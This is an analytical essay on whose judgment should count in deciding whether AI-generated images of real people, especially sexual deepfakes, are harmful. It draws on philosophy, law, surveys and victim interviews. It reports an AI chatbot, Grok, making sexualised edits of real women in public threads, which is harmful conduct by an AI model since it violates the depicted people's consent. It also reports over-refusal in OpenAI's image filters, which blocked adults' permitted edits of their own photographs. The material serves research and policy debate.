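# Whose judgment should count for harm in AI-generated images of real people

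## Who has a stake in a generated image of a real person, and what is being decided?

An AI image generator turns a written description, a photograph or both into a new picture. It can produce a convincing image of a real person doing something they never did. Some of these images are welcome, such as a birthday card or a tidied-up portrait for a work profile. Others are sexual images of people who never agreed to them, or invented scenes that damage a reputation. The provider, meaning the company that builds or offers the generator and sets its rules, has to decide which of these images the generator will make, and the people with a stake in that decision often disagree about which ones do harm.

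Four parties have a stake in a generated image of a real person. The requester asks the generator to make or alter the image. The depicted person is the real person whom the image shows or appears to show. A viewer is anyone else who sees or judges the image, such as a friend who receives it, a stranger who scrolls past it, or a rater, someone a company or research team recruits to score images for harm. The community is a group to which the depicted person belongs, and its other members may feel the effects of the image even though it doesn't show them.

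The community's stake is the least obvious of these, but an example from politics shows it. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 46 women and four men depicted in, or associated with, sexual deepfakes, or about one in six of the women. "Associated with" is a broad category. Only eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online, while 22 had a page that set their portrait or biography beside a link to an undressing tool. A politician who finds her own name on such a site learns about one attack, and it takes a count across the parliament to show that the targets are mostly women.

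### Two requests

A man uploads a photograph that a colleague posted from her beach holiday and asks the generator to put her in lingerie and change her pose. Requests like this are common where a tool allows them. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) studied sexualised images that the chatbot Grok made in public threads. It found that 54.1% of the conversations involved a change into a sexualised outfit and that 22.7% of the targets were private individuals.

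The requester may say that the picture is for him alone, that his colleague will never know, and that it is no worse than a daydream. If someone told her, she might answer that he took her face and body for a purpose she would have refused, and that she has to sit next to him on Monday. Viewers would probably disagree. A friend who receives the picture may believe it is real, while a rater who sees only the finished image may see a woman in lingerie and score it as harmless. Other women in the office may conclude that posting holiday photographs is now risky, and stop.

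In the other request, someone names a serving health minister and asks for a realistic picture of the minister asleep in a hospital bed while patients wait on trolleys in the corridor. The requester calls it satire and says a minister who could refuse permission would approve only flattering pictures. The minister replies that the scene never happened and that a realistic picture will pass for a photograph. Being forced to speak up against a fake image is also a harm, which Bariach, Hogan and McBride (2024) list separately in *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation*. Viewers who see the picture on a comedy page get the joke, but those who see it cropped and without a caption a week before an election may not. If the minister belongs to a minority that has long been stereotyped as lazy, other members may see the picture as repeating that insult, even if the requester only meant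 to criticise waiting lists.

### Evidence, permission and blocking

These people make different kinds of claims, and a provider will make mistakes if it treats them all as votes on one question. It helps to ask what standing each party has, meaning whether that party is entitled to give evidence of harm, permit an image, or block it.

Evidence is a report about what an image does. A viewer who says "I took it for a photograph" gives evidence about the minister's picture, and the requester cannot rebut it by saying he meant it as a joke. Anyone who knows something relevant can supply evidence, and other people can check it, add to it or outweigh it with evidence of their own.

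Permission works differently because it changes what is acceptable instead of reporting a fact. If the colleague had requested the lingerie picture of herself, the identical image would not wrong her. A survey of a thousand viewers could not replace her agreement, and anyone else who requests the image can only relay her permission. A non-consensual intimate image is usually defined as a nude or sexual image of a real person that someone makes or shares without that person's consent, whether with a camera or a generator.

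Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) argue in *Can AI be Consentful?* that people can agree to an initial use of their data but cannot meaningfully agree to all the images it might later yield, or to how far those images spread. A colleague who lets the company retouch her photograph for its website has not agreed to an image of herself in lingerie. An image can also harm others even if the depicted person agrees to it. The minister might approve a fake photograph of the minister carrying a child out of a flood, but it would still deceive voters.

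To block an image is to stop it whatever the other parties think. A person can have this power even where no one needs permission to depict them. An opt-in rule forbids depicting a person until they agree, while an opt-out rule allows it until they object. If the person says nothing, only the opt-in rule stops the image. OpenAI has used both kinds of rule. Its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) allowed pictures of adult public figures unless they opted out, while its *Creating images and videos in line with our policies*, from July of that year, told users not to edit images of any real individual without that person's explicit consent. Applied to the two requests, these rules give the colleague the protection she would want. They also let the minister stop the hospital-bed picture, along with every other picture of the minister, by filing one objection.

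This scheme does not cover sexual images of children, because nobody can give permission that would make one acceptable. The child cannot consent, and a parent has no authority to consent for them. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) note in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* that such material is never consensual and that some legal definitions do not require a real child. The objection therefore cannot rest only on the wrong to the child in the picture. Another ground, given in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which introduced the EU's ban on undressing tools, is that the material risks normalising sexual violence against children. American law is narrower where the child is wholly invented. The Supreme Court held in 2002 that such images are protected speech unless obscene, but that protection does not extend to images of an identifiable child.

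Because no one can give permission for a prohibited image of a child, the other parties have nothing to weigh either. A requester's promise to keep the image private doesn't change that, nor does a panel of raters who see no harm. Providers tend to refuse much more than the prohibited material. At launch in 2025, OpenAI refused all edits to uploaded photographs of realistic children, even harmless ones, and tuned its classifier to treat doubtful cases as children. In the company's tests, the classifier caught 97% of the pictures of children, but about a fifth of the pictures it labelled as children showed something else, so some young-looking adults could not edit their own photographs. For ordinary pictures, such as a child's face on a birthday card, a parent's permission can still count.

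### Who is identifiable

A depicted person has a claim only if the image depicts someone in particular. A person is identifiable when others can recognise them from their face, body, name or context. The features that allow this recognition, including the voice in a video, are the person's likeness. After reviewing a century and a half of court cases, Bariach and colleagues concluded that identifiability depends on viewers' collective recognition rather than on any single objective trait. One man sued the rapper Cardi B because an album cover showed his back tattoos on a model whose face was not visible. The court treated whether he was "sufficiently identifiable" as a question for a jury.

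Software does not remove the difficulty of judging who is in an image. *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (2026) points out that recognition models mostly compare faces, whereas people also go by body shape, posture and signs of age. Mai and colleagues found no official guidance on how close a generated image must come to its target, which features count, or whether an automated tool has to reach the same answer as a human investigator. Suppose the man crops the colleague's head out of the edited holiday photograph. A face-matching filter finds no match and a rater sees an anonymous body, but three people in the office recognize the colleague from the tattoo and the beach. A few people close to the depicted person can therefore judge identity better than a large panel of strangers.

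Who is exposed also depends on how the likeness gets into the image. A text prompt works only if the model has already learned what the named person looks like, which in practice favours people with many labelled pictures online, such as the minister but almost certainly not the colleague. An uploaded photograph supplies the likeness itself, so an editing tool exposes everyone who has ever appeared in a picture. With a handful of photographs and an ordinary computer, a user can also create a small add-on file that enables an openly available model to draw a private person from a text prompt.

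The provider also learns different things from the two routes. If a prompt names the minister, the provider can check that name against a list of objections. An uploaded beach photograph shows that a real person is probably involved, but not who she is or what she has agreed to. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* describes one approach for video, which requires users who upload pictures of people to attest first that they have those people's consent. The provider is then relying on the requester's claim, without confirmation from the person depicted.

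Occasionally even the requester does not know that a real person is involved. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) reports that Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced recognisable people from prompts that apparently named nobody and mentioned only products such as T-shirts, because the model had memorised photographs of real people wearing them. The model is old, so the result is only weak evidence of how often current models do the same.

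### Where the decision falls

Someone can allow or stop a generated image at four points, and not all the parties are present at each one.

| Decision | What exists by then | Who is there to speak |
|---|---|---|
| Generating | A prompt, perhaps an uploaded photograph | The requester |
| Showing | A finished image that only the provider's systems have examined | The requester |
| Distributing | An image in the requester's hands | The requester, then viewers as it reaches them |
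| Removing | An image in circulation | Viewers, community groups, and the depicted person if she has found it |

Providers can split the early decisions further. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a check that refuses some requests before they reach the generator, a second that reads the prompt together with any uploaded image, and a third that examines the finished picture before the user sees it. The second matters most for the holiday photograph, because the photograph is innocent by itself and an instruction to change an outfit can be too. In tests with prompts designed to produce forbidden images, 1.09% of the prompts led to a forbidden image being shown, as did 0.52% of the sexual prompts. These figures measure how well the system applies OpenAI's policy, not whether the policy takes the right people's judgment into account.

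Which decision matters most depends on where the harm arises. Bariach and colleagues think that a misleading picture of a politician may do no harm unless it is shared, whereas some sexual harm begins when the image is made. As Mai and colleagues set out, England and Wales criminalise both creating and sharing an intimate image of an adult without consent, while US federal law covers only sharing. Someone who wanted a sexual fake used to find a tool, upload a picture, generate the image in private and then post it somewhere else. Fontana and colleagues observe that a chatbot that answers in a public thread does all of this in one step, so nobody has a chance to object between the image's creation and its distribution.

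A moderator of posts has an image, a caption, an account, an audience and perhaps a complaint to consider, while a provider writing rules for the first two decisions has only a written prompt and sometimes a photograph. Whether the hospital-bed picture is satire or disinformation depends partly on where it will appear and with what words, and that context does not exist yet. For harms that depend on context, Bariach and colleagues would have the generator mark the image as synthetic and the platforms judge it in its setting.

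Odanga Madung, a technology and human rights fellow at Harvard's Carr Center, rejects the comparison with moderation for a different reason. Madung argues that the deeper violation occurs when the system turns a person's likeness into a sexual fabrication, and that calling undressing tools a moderation problem assumes the harm lies in circulating a distasteful picture. Madung wants edits of real people switched off by default. The argument is persuasive for the holiday photograph, where the provider's system does the undressing. It is less useful for the minister's case, because Madung says the right is not a veto over all synthetic media and covers only uses that harm the person, and whether this use harms the minister is what is in dispute.

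The depicted person is also absent when the image is made. In the EDPS's *Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery and the Protection of Privacy* (2026), data protection authorities from several continents express concern about realistic images of identifiable people made "without their knowledge and consent", and ask for safeguards from the outset as well as quick removal. With removal alone, the victim has to find the images and file the reports herself, as Shultz and colleagues complain of the European rules.

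Her absence also skews what a provider learns from its mistakes. A requester whom the system wrongly refuses notices at once and can complain. A provider can also measure such refusals itself, as OpenAI did in 2025. In tests by outside specialists who tried to break the rules, letting the chat model decline requests raised the score for avoiding forbidden output from 95.5% to 97.1%, but lowered the score for fulfilling acceptable requests from 94.1% to 85.6%. On prompts closer to everyday use, the second score fell by only 0.3 points. The colleague doesn't complain when the system wrongly grants a request, because she probably doesn't know that anyone made it.

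## Can someone be wronged by an image they never see?

Suppose the colleague never finds out about the lingerie picture. The man looks at it at home, shows it to nobody, and treats her at work as he always has. Her reputation, job and peace of mind are unchanged, so if harm is the only ground for complaint, it is hard to say what she could complain about.

Philosophers distinguish harming a person, which makes her worse off, from wronging her, which violates a claim she has on others. The two usually go together, but either can occur alone. Voters who remove a health minister from office make the minister worse off but violate no claim. A trespasser who walks through an empty house and touches nothing violates the owner's claim to decide who comes in, though the owner is no worse off. Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at face value*, calls such acts "bare" wrongings. Another of his examples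 is someone who secretly photographs a person after promising not to.

If only harm counts, the colleague has no complaint as long as the man keeps the picture secret as he promised, and the provider only has to estimate how often such promises fail. But if he can wrong her without harming her, she has a complaint even if he keeps his promise, and no study of the picture's effects would detect the wrong.

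### The secret picture

The philosopher Carl Öhman poses this problem in a thought experiment he calls the "pervert's dilemma". As Kirkpatrick retells it, someone takes pictures a woman has posted online and uses an algorithm to turn them into a pornographic video of her. Neither she nor anyone else except the maker can ever see the video or learn that it exists. Öhman expects most people to think the maker still does something wrong. Yet most people see nothing wrong in an ordinary sexual fantasy about someone, and under these conditions the video seems to differ from a fantasy mainly in how realistic it looks. Anyone who holds both judgments has to find a morally relevant difference between the video and the fantasy or give up one of the judgments.

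For Öhman, sexual fakes differ from fantasy as such because they belong to a social practice in which mostly men make and watch degrading images of women. This would explain why a fake of a famous actress seems worse than one of a powerful male politician. Kirkpatrick replies that most people would still think the maker had wronged the target if he were a rich, straight, white Western man. Benn (2025), in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, worries that arguments about harm to women as a group don't explain what objection the woman in the picture has. On Öhman's account, the colleague's complaint rests on what such pictures do to women generally, so other women could make it almost as well as she could.

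John Danaher gave a more practical answer on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2020). He argued that people can share a file and use it against someone, which they cannot do with a fantasy, and that a fake nobody could ever share is a hypothetical technology. This is correct about real generators, since phones get lost and men who swap pictures with friends may not keep them secure. But it makes the objection one about risk, which would shrink with every improvement in encryption, and the colleague would probably still object if the image were stored more securely.

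### Benn's argument for consent

Benn wants to give the depicted person an objection of her own, one that arises as soon as someone makes the image and doesn't depend on its effects. She starts from a common objection to pornography made with a camera, which concerns what happened in front of the camera. That objection doesn't apply to a generated image, because no such events took place. But this leaves the person shown without a complaint only if abuse during production is the only way that making pornography can wrong the person in it.

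Benn rejects that assumption, because whether an act is ethical doesn't settle whether an image of it is. A photographer may be right to record a war crime, while British law forbids anyone to photograph a witness properly giving evidence in court. The example closest to the colleague's case is a hidden camera in a holiday rental. The couple agreed to have sex but not to be recorded, and a sexual image needs separate consent.

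To get from photographs to generated images, Benn asks what makes an image "of us" and finds two connections. The first is identifiability, which means that the image looks like us. She calls the second a material connection. A photograph records light from a particular body, so it is a photograph of that person even when it is blurred or shows only her feet. Benn quotes Susan Sontag's remark that people would prefer a faded, barely legible photograph of Shakespeare to another glorious Holbein portrait. Because of the material connection, the photograph is still of the colleague after the man has cropped out her head and her tattoo, even though nobody can recognise her.

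Editing does not break either connection. Victorian studios routinely removed wrinkles and slimmed waists, and phones now apply filters before the user takes the picture, so there is no sharp line between photographs and doctored images where consent stops being needed. Benn accepts that the connection can become too weak, but leaves the exact cut-off open. For example, the colleague might have no claim if one pixel of her photograph supplied the skin colour of an invented body.

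The holiday photograph was not originally sexual. To explain how it could become pornography, Benn adapts a definition from the philosopher Michael Rea. On this definition, something is pornography if it is reasonable to believe that most of its intended audience will treat it as pornography. The same nude photograph of Marilyn Monroe could be pornography in *Hustler* but not in *Life*. Adding sexual content to an innocent picture, or placing it among sexual pictures, can therefore turn it into pornography. If the result is also an image of the colleague, the man needed her consent to make it and wronged her by going ahead without it.

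Benn considers two more familiar explanations and finds both inadequate. Defamation requires damage to a reputation, so the objection would disappear in a society that attached no stigma to sex. Privacy is a poor explanation because the man has only invented something and has discovered nothing about the colleague's body.

The argument supports the connection more thoroughly than the need for consent. In the hidden-camera case, the recording also exposes something private, and a sceptic can say that this exposure explains the whole wrong. Benn answers that losing privacy is a violation only when the person has not consented, so the underlying issue is consent. That may be right about privacy, but it doesn't show that consent is needed when nothing private is involved.

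Kirkpatrick describes a case that involves no exposure and no falsehood. A pornographic actor has already performed and released a scene. Someone films a body double repeating it frame by frame, then adds the actor's face. Kirkpatrick thinks the maker wrongs the actor much as a creditor wrongs a debtor by forging a cheque for exactly the sum owed. The creditor has made a decision that belonged to the debtor. Kirkpatrick believes people have the same kind of authority over whether their face and voice are used to create new performances.

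He admits that not everyone will find this convincing when the fake stays private, and calls the disagreement an intuition stalemate. Two other philosophers, Story and Jenkins, think it "not obvious" that someone who makes a sexual fake for his own use and keeps it from others does anything inherently wrong. A survey could measure how many people share each intuition, but it could not establish which one is right.

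A wrong doesn't automatically justify punishment. Sturino (2023), in *Deepfake Technology and Individual Rights*, defends rights over one's likeness while accepting the liberal premise that the state may restrain only conduct that harms others. On that premise, supporters of a law against making sexual images of real people in private must show that doing so causes harm, or argue that violating a right is itself a harm. A provider that declines to make the image isn't punishing anyone, so its decision needs less justification.

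### Complaints that are not about sex

Benn limits her main argument to sexual images. Bell (2025), in *Wronging Persons Through Photographs*, makes a much broader claim and begins with people who felt that a photograph had wronged them. One was Abigail Roberson, a teenager in Rochester, New York, who sat for a studio portrait meant for friends and family. Without her knowledge, the picture appeared on 25,000 posters for Franklin Mills Flour, under the words "Flour of the Family". People recognised her and jeered, and according to her lawsuit the shock confined her to bed. The portrait was conventional and revealed nothing private, and she had been happy to have it taken.

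Bell argues that people use their faces to present themselves to others, as when they endorse products, claim online profiles or put their names to books. Someone who uses a person's recognisable photograph for his own ends without her consent treats one of her tools for presenting herself as his own. Bell concludes that the people who used Roberson's portrait would have wronged her even if she had never learned of the posters. Her own complaint is weak support for that conclusion, since it was about recognition and ridicule. A better example, though he too had found out about his picture, is Erno Nussenzweig, whom Philip-Lorca diCorcia photographed in Times Square with a long lens and without his knowledge. Nussenzweig objected to the taking of the picture itself, partly on religious grounds and partly because he felt he had lost control of his image.

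De Ruiter (2021), in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, regards realistic fakes as suspect but not wrong in themselves, since the technology can also restore a voice to someone who can no longer speak because of illness. She considers whether the person would object to the portrayal, whether it deceives viewers, and what the maker intended. She gives the objection the most weight because a person's face and voice are so closely tied to their identity.

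In *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, Rini and Cohen (2022) describe three kinds of damage. Virtual domination is the treatment of a real woman as a poseable sexual toy. Illocutionary harm is having to speak when one would rather not, typically to deny something absurd. They illustrate it with a legend that Lyndon Johnson wanted to spread a rumour that an opponent had sex with pigs, knowing that nobody would believe it, to make the man deny it. Panoptic gaslighting is a campaign of fake recordings that makes someone doubt her own memory. The threat to memory has some experimental support. In one study Rini and Cohen cite, people watched doctored footage of themselves cheating at gambling, and afterwards agreed to sign confessions to cheating they had not done.

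### Four test cases

The table shows each account's verdict on an image nobody shares, an image labelled as fake, a drawing, and a picture that resembles someone by accident. Several verdicts are inferences, because not every philosopher discussed all four cases.

| Account | Never shared | Labelled as fake | Drawing | Accidental lookalike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benn, on sexual images | Wrong | Wrong | Perhaps, if the artist meant to show her | No wrong |
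| Kirkpatrick | Wrong | Wrong | No wrong | No wrong |
| De Ruiter | Wrong if she would object | Wrong if she would object, but no deception | Outside the account | No wrong |
| Rini and Cohen | Domination only | Domination or a forced denial | A forced denial is possible | A forced denial is possible |
| Bell | Wrong, but less serious | Wrong | Possibly wrong | No wrong |

An image that is never shared poses a problem for two of the accounts. De Ruiter's test clearly allows that a person can be wronged by an image she never sees, because it depends only on whether she would object. But part of De Ruiter's reasoning is that fakes disrupt the social process through which a person's identity takes shape, and Kirkpatrick argues that a file only its maker sees disrupts no such process. Of the harms that Rini and Cohen describe, only domination could apply, because gaslighting requires the victim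 to see the fake and a forced denial requires her to hear of it.

A label changes less than providers might hope because it addresses only deception. Mahr (2026), in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, points to a growing body of research that locates the central harm of sexual deepfakes in making and circulating them without consent. Kirkpatrick compares a disclaimer to admitting to a forgery. A clear label on the hospital-bed picture addresses the risk that a voter takes it for a photograph, but an interviewer could still open by asking the minister about naps.

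The accounts disagree most about the drawing. Kirkpatrick permits it because the artist interprets the subject through his own skill and perception. Bell thinks a line drawing could intrude on someone in the same way as a photograph, but notes that people have closer ties to their photographs because they use them to act and identify themselves. The material connection Benn describes is missing if the artist worked from memory. She suggests that the intention to show a particular person might be enough, but does not settle the matter.

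For the lookalike, Benn borrows the philosopher Hilary Putnam's example of an ant that crawls over sand and happens to trace a recognisable caricature of Winston Churchill. The lines are not a picture of Churchill, because the ant has never seen him and does not intend to depict him. Similarly, a requester who asks for an invented woman and gets the colleague's double has not wronged the colleague. He may still harm her badly if the picture circulates and people take it for her. If he keeps posting it after she tells him this, he can no longer call the resemblance an accident.

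Generators complicate this, because their invented people come from photographs of real ones. Benn remarks that if the chain from photograph to output never breaks, everyone in the training data might have a claim against any pornography the model makes. Millions of people would share that claim, and a provider could hardly ask them all. The memorised photographs that researchers recovered from Stable Diffusion are a more manageable example, in which an apparent coincidence was a near copy of a real person's picture. Such an image is of that person by Benn's test, but by Bell's the requester has shown her no disrespect, since he didn't know she existed.

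### Satire, portraits and private imagination

The main objection to a consent rule is that it would forbid too much. Cartoonists do not ask politicians for permission, and sitters often hate their portraits. Kirkpatrick lists four uses of a person's likeness that seem innocent, and an account that condemned all of them would be hard to defend: showing a hairdresser a stranger's photograph, painting a celebrity in oils from a public photograph, drawing a crude caricature of a politician, and using a yearbook picture to prompt a private fantasy.

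He replies that a fantasy stays in the head, while a generated picture is a lasting object in the world, the kind of thing shared rules can govern. This gives him the difference Öhman was looking for. It won't persuade someone who already thinks the secret file is harmless. They will ask why the object's existence matters if nobody can ever find it, and the argument then depends again on the intuition about authority.

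For satire, Kirkpatrick relies on the contrast between depicting a person and simulating one. The caricaturist interprets the politician, while a deepfake system processes the politician's features to produce a performance. This contrast works for a hand-drawn cartoon, but it is harder to apply when someone asks a generator for an obvious cartoon of the minister asleep in the hospital bed. The cartoon isn't presented as the minister's own conduct, which suggests depiction, but the system has used the minister's features as raw material, which suggests simulation. If the use of the features decides it, satirists lose their freedom when they switch from drawing to using a generator, even if the cartoon is the same.

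Bell accepts more of the objection. For Bell, using someone's photograph without consent is a *pro tanto* wrong, meaning one that counts against an act but that other reasons can outweigh. A newspaper may be justified in printing a protester's picture, and a street photographer may have good artistic reasons, but the use is still regrettable. Bell even argues that the press acted wrongly in publishing old photographs of Justin Trudeau in blackface, because the public had a right to know what he had done but no general right to see the pictures. Many readers will take that as a reason to doubt the theory. The theory also gives a provider little guidance, since the minister has a claim that counts for something but no veto, and Bell doesn't say how to weigh that claim.

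Benn avoids most of the difficulty by requiring consent for pornography and perhaps a few other uses, such as advertising a product or illustrating a story about obesity, but not for an unflattering portrait. Her view therefore requires consent for the colleague's picture but not the minister's, whatever tool was used, and it disturbs ordinary practice less than the other replies do. But Benn also thinks that politicians may have grounds to object to fake speeches, and if that extends to fake naps, the problem of satire returns. And because a change of setting can make an innocent picture pornographic, it is unclear whether she should say that a man needs consent to save the unedited beach photograph in a folder of pornography. Most people would find that unpleasant without thinking he needed permission.

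Some private uses seem objectionable even when they aren't sexual. Tech Policy Press' *Deepfakes and Beyond* describes the philosopher Paula Sweeney's example of a man who builds a digital duplicate of his former partner to continue their relationship. Sweeney thinks this traps the woman in something she wanted to end, and compares it to harassment. The comparison is strongest if she knows about the duplicate. If she doesn't, her case is like the colleague's, except that it involves conversation rather than an image of her in lingerie.

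### What a refusal does

The colleague has not refused the secret picture, because nobody asked her. De Ruiter asks whether she would object, which other people can try to predict. The man may predict that she would be flattered, and a provider might ask a panel of women her age. Benn's test is whether she actually consented, and she did not, however others think she would react. Benn's view therefore points towards an opt-in rule for sexual images, since someone who never hears of an image would not know to opt out.

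When a person does refuse, the refusal can count as evidence or as authority. As evidence, it suggests that something is wrong, but the person may be mistaken. Bell treats the testimony of people like Roberson this way, as the right place to start but not as proof, since people sometimes dislike a picture out of vanity. As authority, the refusal itself makes the act wrong, or keeps it wrong, just as a homeowner can turn a visitor away without having to show that the visit would do any damage.

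For sexual images the authority reading is more convincing, because it explains why the colleague's own request would have made the lingerie picture acceptable even though the evidence about the image would have been the same. She may also refuse partly because she predicts, for instance, that the picture would end a friendship, and she may be wrong. The man still can't make the picture acceptable by proving that the friendship would have survived.

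The minister's refusal rests partly on the claim that viewers will mistake the hospital-bed picture for a photograph. That claim is evidence, and viewers can confirm it better than the minister can. Whether the minister also has authority over the picture depends on how far such authority extends beyond sexual images, and the philosophers disagree about that.

If refusing is an exercise of authority, people keep that authority even when they misjudge their own interests. A woman's refusal of a retouched portrait still stands even if the portrait would have helped her career. She may also agree to a sexual fake that later leads to her losing a job. Kirkpatrick holds that her consent is valid even then, so the maker has harmed her without wronging her, the reverse of the secret picture, which wrongs her without harming her. Indifference is different from consent. When people say they don't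 care what happens to their image, Bell regards this as a failure to recognise a real interest, much like carelessness about privacy. On that view, a maker who never asked cannot excuse himself by saying she isn't the type to mind.

Making a bad decision is also different from being in no position to decide. Bell cites Candy Darling, who sat for the photographer Richard Avedon and was reportedly so in awe of him that she allowed a brutal picture she would not otherwise have endorsed. In another project, patients at a psychiatric hospital pressed the shutter release themselves, though many did not fully understand what the pictures were for. In sexual cases, Benn argues that clicking "accept" on a website's terms is consent in name only, and that nobody can consent on another person's behalf, not even a nominated proxy who may lawfully approve that person's surgery.

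## How differently do depicted people and viewers judge harm?

Nobody can consent for the colleague, but researchers can ask people how they would feel in her place. They can also ask strangers how harmful finished images look. If the two groups agreed, a provider could use strangers, who are easy to recruit, to predict what depicted people would object to. The main studies each questioned only one of these groups, so comparing the groups means comparing answers to different questions about different images.

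### Imagining a video of oneself

Brigham, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Violation of my body*, asked 315 American adults to imagine that someone had used AI to make a video of them without their knowledge. The researchers wrote 18 scenarios by varying what the video showed (a sexual act, playing a sport or saying something), who made it (an intimate partner or a stranger) and why (to harm the person, for entertainment or for sexual pleasure). Each respondent read three randomly chosen scenarios and rated how acceptable it would be to make the video, share it privately, post it publicly, repost it and search for it. They also explained their rating for making it.

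In the median scenario, about 90% of respondents called making the video somewhat or totally unacceptable, and about 94% said the same of sharing it, privately or publicly. Responses varied widely with the video's content and purpose. When a partner made the video for entertainment, only 32% objected if it showed them playing a sport, and 45% objected if it showed them saying something. Among the sexual scenarios, objections were lowest, at 82%, when a partner made the video for sexual pleasure.

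The colleague's case combines sexual content, a sexual purpose and a maker she isn't intimate with, and each of these factors made respondents less accepting of at least some videos. None of these scenarios matches hers exactly, because the maker is a workmate rather than a partner or a stranger, and a still picture in lingerie is milder than a video of a sexual act.

Respondents cared about purpose even when the content was innocent. They were fairly relaxed about sports videos, but much less so when the maker's purpose was sexual pleasure, which one respondent called "really creepy". A viewer would see only a person playing a sport. Respondents were also more lenient towards a partner than a stranger unless the partner meant harm, which a viewer usually can't see either.

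Men were more accepting than other respondents, mainly when the maker was a partner. Having a partner rather than a stranger make the video multiplied men's odds of giving a more accepting rating by about six, and everyone else's by less than two. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A few respondents said they would be flattered if a partner made a sexual video of them, and most of those who saw it as a compliment or as part of a partner's fantasy were men. So a man who predicts that a colleague who isn't his partner would be flattered may be describing how he would feel himself.

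The reasons people gave divide roughly as the philosophers' views do. People who objected to a video most often cited lack of consent, followed by possible harm, while those who accepted one most often said it would do no harm. One respondent wrote of a partner's sexual video, "As long as it doesn't get shared I think it's ok." Another called a stranger's sexual video "a violation of my body".

The survey's scenario also resembles Öhman's secret video, because the researchers told respondents to assume they didn't know the video existed. Most respondents still objected. But the researchers didn't tell them the video would stay secret, so some may have objected to the risk of a leak and others to the making of the video. The ratings don't separate these two objections.

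Of 154 people who read about a partner making a synthetic sexual video of them, none thought it totally acceptable for the partner to do so without asking, but 116 thought it totally acceptable for a couple to make real intimate images by agreement. This suggests that many respondents were not simply objecting to sexual images, and it fits the view that permission changes what is acceptable. The comparison isn't clean, though, because the images made by agreement were also real. One respondent said they would rather perform the act themselves than have a partner generate a fake of it.

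Respondents were much less strict about people who search for such videos. In the median scenario, only 53% objected to someone searching for the video, even though it showed the respondent. Brigham and colleagues suggest that people who search online feel part of an anonymous crowd in which nobody is individually responsible. If so, people who imagine themselves as the depicted person still don't fully appreciate how much each new viewer adds to the harm.

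### What the wider public thinks

*Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries. Respondents considered sexual deepfakes harmful, although public awareness of them was still low. A separate abstract on the same survey, *Attitudes Towards and Knowledge of Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery in 10 Countries* (Henry, Beard and Berryessa, 2024), adds that people in every country saw harm, especially women. In the survey, 2.2% of respondents said someone had targeted them and 1.8% admitted to targeting someone else, with men reporting both more often than women.

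The 2.2% can include only people who had found out, so it leaves out anyone in the colleague's position. Surveys of the public also reach few people with direct experience. Of 16,000 respondents, only about 350 said someone had made or shared such an image of them. At the same rate, a sample of 315 would contain about seven. Most survey answers about being depicted therefore come from people who are imagining it, including some who imagine it vividly and object strongly.

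In *Deepfake Privacy*, Kugler and Pace (2021) tested whether labelling deepfake videos as fictional makes them seem less wrong. Their main study asked a representative sample of American adults about sexual and non-sexual videos. Respondents saw the sexual videos as extremely harmful and overwhelmingly wanted criminal penalties for the makers, and labels did not make these videos seem less wrong. The non-sexual videos seemed substantially less wrong when they were labelled, or when they didn't show something inherently discrediting, such as illegal drug use. In a follow-up study, respondents rated sexual deepfakes as just as harmful as real intimate images spread without consent, and their makers as slightly more blameworthy.

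These results support treating the two requests differently. A label doesn't make the lingerie picture more acceptable to the public, which is consistent with the accounts on which the picture is wrong even if it deceives no one. A label should help more with the hospital-bed picture, but how much more is uncertain. Sleeping while patients wait is discreditable for a minister even if it isn't illegal, and viewers may blame the maker for depicting it even when they know the scene is invented.

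All three surveys are now old for this subject. Kugler and Pace published in November 2021. According to Indicator's research summary, *synthetic non consensual intimate imagery*, the ten-country survey took place in mid-2023, and Brigham and colleagues presented their results in August 2024. All three predate the sexualised edits in public Grok threads that Fontana and colleagues measured. Attitudes may have hardened since, as more people came to know a victim. They may also have softened as the tools became easier to use, which Brigham and colleagues thought possible. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the finding, which appears in both American studies, that people judge sexual fakes more severely than other fakes.

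### People who have been depicted

The best evidence about consequences comes from interviews. For *It's Torture for the Soul* (2020), McGlynn, Johnson and colleagues interviewed 75 people between November 2017 and July 2018, 25 each in Britain, Australia and New Zealand. Someone had made or shared a sexual image of each participant without consent, or threatened to share one. Very few participants had been the target of a digitally altered image.

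The researchers describe five connected harms. Social rupture is a break so complete that people divided their lives into before and after. Constancy means that the images could always resurface, and each new viewing repeated the abuse. Existential threat is the accompanying fear. One woman, Heather (the names are pseudonyms), felt apprehensive whenever an email arrived, in case it brought news that someone had finally shared her images. Many participants also experienced isolation, withdrawing from friends, family and the internet, and constrained liberty, losing some of their freedom to live as they had before.

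Someone who saw only the image would miss much of this. Anna changed her hair colour and put on weight so that people wouldn't recognise her. Stephen checked his phone so constantly that his work suffered. Tia faced an increased risk of so-called honour-based violence, and Amara received racist as well as misogynistic abuse. A rater might well have scored these four people's images similarly, because the differences in their experiences came from their families, their jobs and the people who saw the pictures.

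Outsiders also can't tell from the type of abuse how bad the consequences are. McGlynn and colleagues found that the form and context of the abuse did not determine the degree of harm, and that people abused by a partner described much the same harms as people abused by a stranger. Louise took an overdose after someone threatened to release images of her, and at the time of the interview she still didn't know whether they would ever come out. A panel ranking the cases by severity would probably have put a threat below publication.

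The interviews can't show how common such consequences are. Participants volunteered, often after seeing an advertisement, and people who had suffered badly may have been more willing to come forward. Two-thirds were under 30 and 89% were women, and the researchers say they had too few participants from ethnic minorities to examine race in depth. Everyone interviewed also knew about the image or the threat, so the study can't show whether an image harms someone who doesn't know about it.

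Most participants had lost control of real photographs, so the findings may not all apply to generated images. Some harms should be the same, because a generated file can resurface as easily as a photograph, and an employer or relative who believes it is real will react in the same way. Other harms may differ. A woman who knows that the body in the picture isn't hers has not had her own body exposed, though she may also have to persuade people of that.

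### What raters see in a finished image

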